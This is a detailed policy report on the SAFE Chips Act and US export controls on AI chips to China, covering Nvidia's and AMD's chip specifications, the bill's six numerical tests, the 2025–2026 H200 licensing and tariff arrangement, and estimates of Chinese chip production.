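Commerce could probably restrict more chips than the bill does, even during the first 30 months. ECRA would still allow it to add items to the control list, revoke licenses or attach conditions to them, and restrict sales to particular foreign buyers. It could also tell an individual company that it needed a license, as it did with Nvidia and the H20 in April 2025. The bill repeals none of these powers. Its 30-month freeze covers changes to the definition of an advanced chip "for purposes of this section," which suggests that the rest of ECRA would work as before.

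Commerce could refuse every application to sell the H20 in China, although the bill would not require it to. A later Secretary could reverse that decision just as easily. Nothing in the text gives companies a right to sell chips that fall below the bill's limits, so a chipmaker's argument that Congress meant to leave those chips on the market by setting precise limits would seem weak.

The bill is less clear on whether Commerce could bring weaker chips under the mandatory ban before the 30 months were up. BIS could add them to 3A090, and the bill covers whatever BIS classifies there. But this would let Commerce expand the definition without the committee vote and briefing that the bill requires for changing the technical limits. A court could reasonably decide either way. If it ruled against Commerce, BIS could still require licenses for the added chips and deny applications under its ordinary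 rules.

The bill does not cover remote use of chips, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on it in November 2026 under its existing powers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to businesses headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on the day it was published.

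## Which chips would it bar, and which could still be sold?

The SAFE Chips Act would bar sales of Nvidia's H200 and its main Blackwell data-center chips to China. Nvidia's H20 would probably stay legal, although it passes some of the bill's tests by 2% or less. AMD's MI308 would probably be barred, although the trade press expected it to stay legal too. Gaming cards would be exempt regardless of speed.

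### Measuring computing speed

Three of the bill's six numerical tests use total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, the two measures that BIS adopted in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives both formulas in its text of ECCN 3A090:

- TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
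- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip could in theory perform each second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step in running an AI model. The formula counts this as two operations, as manufacturers usually do, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies.

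The H20, for example, can perform 74 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that gives 148 trillion operations a second, or 148 teraflops, the speed listed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Multiplying 148 by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368. The H20 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, at 296 teraflops, but its TPP is the same, because 296 × 8 is also 2,368. Without the adjustment for bit length, the H20 would seem twice as powerful with 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

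Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, a technique called sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the faster speed that results. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity. Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 teraflops for 16-bit numbers with sparsity, so BIS counts half that, 989.5 teraflops. This gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's.

For performance density, the applicable die area is the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that process data. It includes only dies with modern "non-planar" transistors and excludes memory. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, a specifications database, lists the H200's die area as 814 square millimeters. The H20 uses the same basic die with fewer working cores, so its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. The H200's is about 19.4.

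TPP is easy to check against a data sheet, but it measures the speed a manufacturer claims, which can be far from the speed users get. AMD advertises its MI300X at 1,307 teraflops, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an independent benchmark in which the chip reached only about 620, and attributes the gap to immature software. TPP would rank the MI300X above Nvidia's H100, although the survey notes that it was slower in practice.

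### Why memory and links between chips matter

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that even a fast AI chip often sits idle waiting for data if its memory is slow.

Memory speed matters most when a model is writing an answer. To produce each token, which is a word or part of one, the chip has to read most or all of the model's internal numbers from memory. Suppose those numbers take up 70 gigabytes. The H20, with a DRAM bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), could read them about 57 times a second, so it could write at most about 57 tokens a second for one user. The H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s, could write at most about 48.

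This helps explain why the H20 was more useful than its TPP suggested. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank IFP, put the H20 at 20% faster than the H100 for inference, even though the H100 has nearly seven times its TPP. The H20's memory is also about 20% faster than the H100's. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because one reading of the model can serve all of them and computing speed becomes the bottleneck. Training also depends more on computing speed.

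Interconnect bandwidth matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. Developers split them across several chips, which exchange partial results many times for every token. Chips that train a model together must also repeatedly combine their adjustments to it. If the links are slow, the chips spend time waiting for each other's data. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists the H20 with the same 900 GB/s links as the H100 (Chiao, 2023).

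### The six numerical tests

A chip would count as advanced if it met any one of the bill's six tests. Two of the tests have two parts, both of which a chip would have to meet. The table shows how the H20 compares.

| Test in the bill | H20 | How far the H20 is from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | 51% below |
| TPP of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | 1.3% below on TPP; over on density |
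| TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | Over on TPP; 9% below on density |
| DRAM bandwidth of 4,100 GB/s or more | 4,000 GB/s | 2.4% below |
| Interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more | 900 GB/s | 18% below |
| DRAM and interconnect bandwidth of 5,000 GB/s or more combined | 4,900 GB/s | 2% below |

The H20 passes the third test partly because its switched-off cores still count toward its die area. If Nvidia had designed a new die with the same speed and an area of 740 square millimeters or less, the performance density would have been at least 3.2 and the bill would have barred the chip.

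The last test is the most uncertain, because the bill does not define interconnect bandwidth. The table includes only NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between its own chips. The H20 also has a standard 128 GB/s PCIe connection to the rest of the server. Adding it would bring the combined total to 5,028 GB/s, enough for the bill to bar the H20.

Commerce would probably count only NVLink, though the bill's text does not require it to. Senator Pete Ricketts's office described the bill as covering chips "more powerful than those currently licensed," and BIS was licensing the H20 at the time. The argument for also counting PCIe is that BIS's original 2022 limits counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory.

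The three tests of computing speed use BIS's existing limits, but the bill would apply them more strictly. For example, BIS's rules allow a data-center chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a performance density of 2 to be exported to China after notice to BIS if officials do not object, while the bill would bar the export entirely.

### The test based on the control list

A chip that passed all six numerical tests could still be illegal to sell, because the bill also covers items on BIS's control list and products similar to them.

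The listing adds little for most processors, because 3A090 uses the same limits on computing speed. It matters more for finished equipment, because the numerical tests apply only to chips. The bill would cover a server full of H200s because BIS lists such computers under 4A090.

The clause on similar products is harder to interpret because the bill does not specify how similar two chips would have to be. Commerce would be more likely to use it against a new chip that did the same work as a banned one while staying under the numerical limits than against the H20, which the sponsors evidently meant to leave on the market. An official could argue that the H20 is functionally equivalent to a banned chip, since it shares the H100's basic die and fast links, and a Chinese company that only wanted to run a finished model might consider it just as good. But this reading would make the numerical limits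 nearly pointless.

### How six chips would fare

The next table applies the tests to six chips. The B300 is a leading Blackwell data-center chip, and the B30A is a weaker version that Nvidia proposed for China. The RTX 4090 is a high-end gaming card. Interconnect figures exclude PCIe, except for the RTX 4090, which has no faster link.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Likely result |
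|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | Legal, unless PCIe counts |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 | Barred |
| Nvidia B300 | About 58,000 or more | Over 30 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Barred |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | About 29,000 or more | Over 30 | About 4,000 (estimate) | About 900 (estimate) | Barred |
| AMD MI308 | Not published | Not published | Probably 5,300 | Probably 896 | Probably barred |
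| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 64 | Exempt as a gaming product |

The H200 fails every test except interconnect bandwidth. At its performance density, the TPP limit is 1,600, and the H200 has almost ten times that.

The Blackwell figures are partly estimates. IFP calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and more than 18 times over the existing control limit. Both comparisons imply a TPP of roughly 29,000 or more. IFP said the B30A has half the B300's performance, which puts the B300 at about 58,000 or more. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* cites Nvidia's figure of 8,000 GB/s for the memory bandwidth of the B100, an earlier Blackwell chip, and the B300's memory is equally fast.

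If Nvidia also halved the B30A's memory and links, the chip's bandwidth would be about the same as the H20's. It would then pass all three bandwidth tests, and the bill would bar it only for its computing speed.

The bill would not bar the RTX 4090, even though its TPP is over 4,800, because the bill excludes products not meant for data centers and Nvidia designed and marketed the card for gaming computers. A list by the research firm TrendForce in TweakTown's *AMD's upgraded Instinct MI350 with newer 4nm node* includes the card among the chips under the 2023 controls. Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reported that gaming cards would be exempt only if BIS had not listed them under 3A090 or 4A090, but the U.S. Senate text contains no such condition.

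### Would AMD's MI308 stay legal?

Tom's Hardware also reported that the H20 and MI308 were both within the bill's limits. Both chips needed a license for export to China, although Tom's Hardware reported that the companies could ship them without one. Global Trade Alert's *Government imposes export license requirement on AMD's MI308 chips to China* (2025) records that AMD announced an indefinite license requirement for the MI308 in April 2025, the same month as the H20 requirement.

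The claim that the MI308 was within the limits is probably wrong as well. AMD does not appear to have published a data sheet for the chip, so its memory speed has to be inferred from the MI300X, the chip it is based on. AMD lists the MI300X's peak memory bandwidth as 5,300 GB/s. Asia Times described the MI308 as a downgraded MI300 that met US export rules. Those rules did not restrict memory speed, so AMD, like Nvidia with the H20, had no legal reason to slow the memory.

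*AMD Radeon Instinct MI308X*, an entry in the third-party database FPSBench, weakly supports this inference. It lists 192 gigabytes of memory and an 8,192-bit memory connection, the same as the MI300X. But it also lists the same number of processing units and clock speed, which would put the MI308 far above the 2023 limits, so FPSBench may have copied the MI300X's entry.

If the MI308 kept the MI300X's memory, its DRAM bandwidth would be 29% over the bill's limit of 4,100 GB/s. That bandwidth alone would also exceed the bill's limit of 5,000 GB/s for DRAM bandwidth and links to other chips combined. Commerce would then have to refuse new licenses for the MI308, one of the two main chips it was licensing for China when the senators introduced the bill. This would contradict the sponsors' claim that the bill covered only chips more powerful than those already licensed.

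The drafters may have set the bandwidth limits with the H20 in mind, since two of the three are only slightly above its specifications. That would favor Nvidia, which would still have a legal data-center chip for China while AMD had to redesign its own. AMD might not have to change much, since switching off two of the MI300X's eight memory stacks would lower its bandwidth to about 4,000 GB/s. Congress could instead raise the memory and combined limits enough to allow the MI308. The H200 would still be illegal to sell because of its computing speed.

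### Chips designed just below the limits

Chipmakers have designed products around each set of American limits so far, as Nvidia did with the A800, H800 and H20. Nvidia's L20, a smaller data-center chip that Tom's Hardware expected to stay legal, also comes very close to a limit, with a performance density of about 3.14 against a limit of 3.2. That density is its TPP of 1,912, calculated from the speed Chiao lists, divided by its die area of about 609 square millimeters.

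A chip below the limits could still need a license. AMD also designed a weaker chip for China, but the Commerce Department judged it too powerful to sell without one, according to Fortune (2024).

A limit can still serve its purpose when companies design chips to fit within it. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's TPP, so the rules did keep its computing speed well below what was available. Limits work less well when they leave out something buyers value. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that some chips outside its 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as restricted ones, and the 2023 limits left out memory speed.

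The bill's bandwidth tests would fill that gap for future chips while still allowing sales of the H20. A similar single-die chip could compute only about 1% faster than the H20, with about 2% more memory bandwidth, before reaching a limit. But a designer could increase computing speed much more by spreading the processor over more silicon. A chip with a performance density below 1.6 could have a TPP of almost 4,800, twice the H20's. It would need about 3,000 square millimeters of logic dies, nearly four times the area of the H20's die. Such a chip would be expensive, but AMD already builds its AI chips from many separate dies.

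The tests also don't measure a chip's memory capacity or count how many chips a customer buys. Seven H20s together have a higher TPP than one H200. They would be less convenient because they need more power and more links, but the bill doesn't cap quantity. Any cap would have to come from BIS's ordinary licensing.

BIS has seen the same problem with other fixed numbers. It had told chip factories to be suspicious of orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the tiny switches in a processor. In January 2025, it warned that a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product, so it made factories presume that many advanced chips were restricted. One way to overcome the presumption was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion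 transistors.

Officials sometimes set technical thresholds to cover particular chips. In January 2026 the administration imposed a tariff on chips within two narrow ranges of TPP and DRAM bandwidth. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* says the administration designed the ranges to capture products such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The second range starts just above a TPP of 20,800, so close to the MI325X's TPP that rounding can change whether the chip falls inside it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* rounds the chip's speed to 1,300 teraflops, which gives a TPP of exactly 20,800 and would leave it outside the range, while AMD's more precise figure of about 1,307 puts it inside.

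Other proposals would set the limits differently. In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would change as China's own chips improved. A House bill, H.R. 6875, would keep the limits fixed. It has the same limits on computing speed as the SAFE Chips Act, but according to Congress Docket it would set a lower bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s, far below the H20's memory speed.

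Fixed limits help companies, which spend years designing a chip and need to know whether they will be able to sell it. The bill would give them that certainty for 30 months, unless Commerce used the clause on similar products or its ordinary licensing powers to block a chip that passed all six tests.

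## What did the Trump administration allow after the bill was introduced?

The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, which the SAFE Chips Act would prohibit. By May 2026 the administration had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. China's government then held up most of the purchases, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

### The H200 decision

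On 8 December 2025, Trump (2025) announced on his social network, Truth Social, that Nvidia could ship the H200 chip to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that protected national security. He wrote that the United States would receive 25%, but did not specify of what. He also wrote that he had told Xi Jinping, who "responded positively." Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Trump had deliberated with advisers for weeks.

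Fortune (2025) reported that the decision excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Rubin generation due to follow them. Albergotti (2025), who first reported the decision, wrote that other American chipmakers could sell on the same terms.

Trump defended the sales mainly on economic grounds, saying they would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, meaning chips such as the H20. His claim that nobody wanted them was exaggerated, since Nvidia had built up a large stock of H20s for Chinese customers before the April 2025 license requirement.

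In January, the Commerce Department added a strategic reason for allowing the sales. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Albergotti likewise described the decision as an attempt to find a middle ground that would keep American technology the worldwide standard. On this view, Chinese developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips will keep needing them.

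### The January 2026 rule

Trump's post did not change the export regulations. H200 applications stayed under a presumption of denial until 15 January 2026, when a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect. The rule moved a chip to case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth was below 6,500 GB/s.

Nvidia's H200 is about 25% below the rule's ceilings on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, is less than 1% below the TPP ceiling. For a chip with the H200's performance density, the SAFE Chips Act would set a TPP limit about one-thirteenth of the rule's ceiling.

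Companies still needed a license for every sale, and the easier review applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to reexport the same chips from another country, or to transfer them within China, remained under a presumption of denial. The same presumption still applied to sales to Chinese companies' data centers in other countries, such as Malaysia, and to sales to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

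To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter had to show or certify that:

- the sale would not delay any American customer's order, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
- its total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured by TPP, would be no more than half of what it had shipped for use in the United States since the chip went on sale;
- the chips were not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no military user or company on the Entity List would have remote access to them;
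- the buyer had adequate physical security and screened its own customers;
- an independent American laboratory would test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's specifications.

The first condition resembled the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had just helped to defeat. But the rule gave American buyers no right to claim chips that a Chinese company had ordered. They had to rely on the exporter's certification that the sale would not delay their orders.

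The volume limit capped a company's exports of a chip to China at half the number it had shipped to American customers. A company that had sold a chip only in China would therefore have an allowance of zero. On its face, this would keep the H20 under a presumption of denial, even though BIS said that the rule covered chips less advanced than the H200. The SAFE Chips Act would instead bar the H200 and probably leave the H20 on the market.

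The rule also set conditions for cloud companies. The exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users who were based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose parent companies were. A cloud company also needed BIS's permission to share the weights (the internal numbers) of a model trained on the chips with users not disclosed in the license application. Read literally, this would stop a company such as Alibaba from letting anyone download a model it had trained on licensed H200s, although Chinese developers often release their models this way.

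The effectiveness of these conditions depended on accurate information. Laboratory tests can confirm that a chip is no faster than the application states, but not who will use it in China. For that, officials relied largely on what the buyer told the exporter, although BIS said it would routinely check the certifications.

BIS also published no estimate of how many chips China might buy or what its AI companies and armed forces could do with them. The SAFE Chips Act would require Commerce to give Congress an assessment of those effects before changing the limits.

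### How the government would collect its 25%

The government collected its share through a tariff. On 14 January, the day before the rule took effect, Trump issued the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House) under a 1962 law that lets a President restrict imports for national-security reasons. It put a 25% duty on a narrow set of advanced chips and on products containing them. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the duty covered only imports not intended for use in the United States, so a company buying the same chips for an American data center would not pay it. A Bloomberg headline that appears in Clifford's *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (2026) described the tariff as part of the Nvidia deal.

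The government could use an import duty to collect money on chips bound for China because the conditions in the BIS rule led Nvidia to send them through the United States first. The manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have had no reason to do this. But only exports from the United States qualified for the easier review, and the laboratory tests had to take place there. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the country, pay the duty, have them tested and ship them back across the Pacific. It would owe $25 million on chips with a declared value of $100 million.

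Under this arrangement, the government would tax an import instead of taking a share of export revenue, as in the 15% share of H20 sales that the administration announced in August 2025.

### Ten approved buyers and few deliveries

China's government was slow to accept the offer. On 13 January, the day BIS released its rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a Bloomberg headline in which David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy.

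By May, American officials had licensed sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under the licenses, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

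The buyers also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which reviewed every purchase individually and for months let almost none through. Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. In mid-July, an American trade official told a congressional hearing that companies had shipped only a very small quantity of chips under the licenses.

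Chinese officials wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, but Chinese chipmakers could not yet match the H200 for training AI models, so the government rationed it. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training. For inference, the government wanted them to use Chinese chips first. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 H200s, according to the report, which AsiaOne cited.

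The first sizable deliveries came in the summer. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China and steered them toward Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong did not have enough electricity to run so many chips. At that point Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers.

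Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The Chinese government had still not approved large-scale imports.

Prices in China's unofficial market suggest that Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government would let in. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of the chips, about three times the price a year earlier. These prices are at odds with Nvidia's earlier statement, reported in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), that the licenses attracted little interest.

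### Nvidia's revenue from the sales

Nvidia's H200 sales in China were small but growing quickly, according to its accounts. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, those sales made up less than 1% of the company's data-center revenue, Roll Call reported. Nvidia (2026) put that revenue at $89.0 billion, so H200 sales in China came to less than $890 million.

In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-center products to China. That was about 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue it reported. Hopper includes both the H200 and the weaker H20, so some of the $2.4 billion may have come from the H20.

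If the tariff applied to the full price of those products, the government would have collected about $600 million. The actual amount could differ, because customs officials charge duty on the value declared when a product enters the country, and that value may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If the $2.4 billion in revenue had come from selling all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price.

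### Xi's visit to Washington

Senate Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to press for votes on several export-control bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of negotiating away American controls. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, replied that Trump had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

The visit seems to have had little effect on chip sales. The United States was still reviewing H200 sales case by case in early December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). A few more companies in China had received chips by November, but six weeks after the visit the Chinese government had still not approved large imports.

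Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan in October 2025 may have mattered more to the H200 decision. Reuters linked the decision to the trade negotiations around that summit, although Trump announced it more than five weeks later.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

Nvidia ended the sales itself. On 17 November 2026, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

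China's import restrictions are one likely cause. The stock in Hong Kong was already about three times the total Chinese officials had reportedly been willing to allow, so Nvidia had no need to send more. But the restrictions do not fully explain the decision, because sales had at least doubled in a quarter and Nvidia could presumably have kept selling from its stock, 10,000 chips at a time, as Chinese officials gave permission.

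US politics may explain the rest. Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the H200 in China, had resigned the week before Kress's statement. On the day of the statement, Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national-security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the committee's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace." The administration had also just announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips. Nvidia had more to lose in Washington than it was earning from H200s in China, though none of this proves that it stopped selling them for political reasons.

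### Which sales would the bill have stopped?

If the SAFE Chips Act had become law on 4 December 2025, the Commerce Department would have had to refuse all the H200 licenses, regardless of customer approval, laboratory tests or a payment to the government. It would also have had to refuse any license for AMD's MI325X, and probably any for the MI308.

The bill would probably still have allowed licenses for the H20, though the January rule makes this slightly less certain. The bill doesn't define interconnect bandwidth, and the rule's definition expressly includes connections like the H20's PCIe link. If Commerce used that definition to apply the bill, it would have to refuse licenses for the H20 too.

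US export licenses covered far more H200s than China's government let in, so the number the bill would have kept out of China depends on whether one counts the chips licensed or the chips that entered.

| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| US licenses, by May 2026 | Up to about 1 million, if all ten companies could buy 100,000 |
| Orders from Chinese companies | No confirmed total |
| Purchases that China might allow, as of July | Fewer than 200,000 |
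| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, by mid-August | About 20,000 |
| Deliveries to large internet companies, by early November | About 10,000 each for "several" companies |
| Stock in Hong Kong, early November | About 600,000 |

The confirmed deliveries probably add up to several tens of thousands of chips, though Nvidia's revenue suggests a somewhat higher number. Nvidia does not publish its prices, but the unofficial price of a server in late 2025 works out to roughly $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the machine. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion would have bought about 80,000 H200s, and the previous quarter's sales could have included as many as 30,000 more. Some of these chips may have stayed in Hong Kong or gone to buyers that the press reports did not count.

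On this evidence, the bill would have kept between a few tens of thousands and about 110,000 H200s from Chinese customers in its first year, at most about a tenth of the number the United States had licensed. The Chinese government was already blocking most of the rest, though it could have changed its policy at any time.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong complicate the count because the bill names Hong Kong alongside China. Commerce would have had to refuse licenses to send them there, whether or not they ever reached the mainland. With no chips in Hong Kong, American officials would also have had no say over when they moved on. As it was, the next decision was mainly up to China's government and Nvidia.

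The bill might have done little to stop another, much larger set of orders. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card is weaker than the H200 and complies with existing export rules. Whether Nvidia could still sell it under the bill would depend on the card's specifications and on whether Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centers.

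Passing the bill in December 2026 would restrict H200 sales less than passing it a year earlier would have. If Nvidia resumed sales, it could probably still supply the approved companies from Hong Kong until their existing licenses expired. To sell H200s to anyone else in China, it would need a new license, which Commerce would have to deny.

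## Would denying these chips slow Chinese AI development?

Refusing to sell China the H200 and Blackwell chips would probably slow its AI developers, but no one has measured by how much. Chinese developers say they are short of computing power, and Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet the need. But the SAFE Chips Act would block only some of the ways Chinese companies get access to American chips, and those companies have gained far more computing power from smuggled and rented chips than from licensed H200s.

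The sponsors' argument depends on the claim that Chinese factories can't make enough good AI chips, so American chips would add to China's computing power rather than replace chips it would have made anyway. It also depends on Chinese companies using the extra power to train and run stronger models, some of which would help the Chinese military. If both are true, refusing to sell would protect the American lead in AI, as long as Chinese companies couldn't get the chips another way. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, went further and called export controls on AI chips the only American policy capable of slowing China's progress in AI.

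### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, sells them under the name Ascend. Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that all of China could make just 200,000 advanced chips that year, though Nvidia's figures were far higher, according to The Wire China. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei alone would ship 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

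Two analyses also compared Huawei's total computing output with Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for CFR, used one scenario at the high end of public estimates and another with twice as many chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, based its 2026 estimate on the memory Huawei could obtain for each type of chip.

| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 |
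|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, for all of China | 200,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, main scenario | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. It expected Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to equal 23 million. Counting China's other chip designers wouldn't narrow the gap much. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, credits companies such as Alibaba and Baidu with about 200,000 H100-equivalents to date, compared with about 700,000 for Huawei.

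The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, according to Epoch AI, which expected the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimated that half of Huawei's chips that year would use slower memory, and only 16% would use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Most of the rest would use stockpiled or smuggled memory. TrendForce reported that Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market.

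Huawei had foreign help with its processors too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies for it through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that these dies had the computing power of about 1 million H100s. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore overstates what China could make on its own. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Huawei would use up the TSMC dies within nine months, but that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would have enough capacity to replace them.

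Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, if it could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers provided would raise that share to about 11%.

Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, has about half the H100's computing speed with 8-bit numbers. It is also slower than the previous flagship, the 910C, which DeepSeek's researchers judged to perform 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking more chips together. One of its systems connects 384, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72.

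The gap is smaller for inference than for training. One version of the Ascend 950 has memory at least as fast as the H100's, and Nvidia has pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. But according to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. The sponsors' claim about scarcity is therefore stronger for training than for inference.

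### How much would American chips add?

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which the Institute for Progress published the day before Trump approved H200 sales, compared how much computing power each country would gain from chips made in 2026. It estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China if there were no American sales and no smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted.

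The ranges are wide partly because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which H200s can't, and it was unclear how much American companies would use this feature. The size of Chinese demand was also uncertain. The paper considered nine scenarios in which China's government provided up to $15 billion in subsidies. It predicted that a Chinese company would have to spend about 50% more to build an H200 cluster that matched an American training cluster, and that the government would cover part of the difference.

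The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of legal sales. The estimate without sales leaves out smuggling, but the scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells, so smuggling accounts for part of the drop in the American lead. The estimate also counts only chips made in 2026, and the United States would keep its advantage in chips from earlier years.

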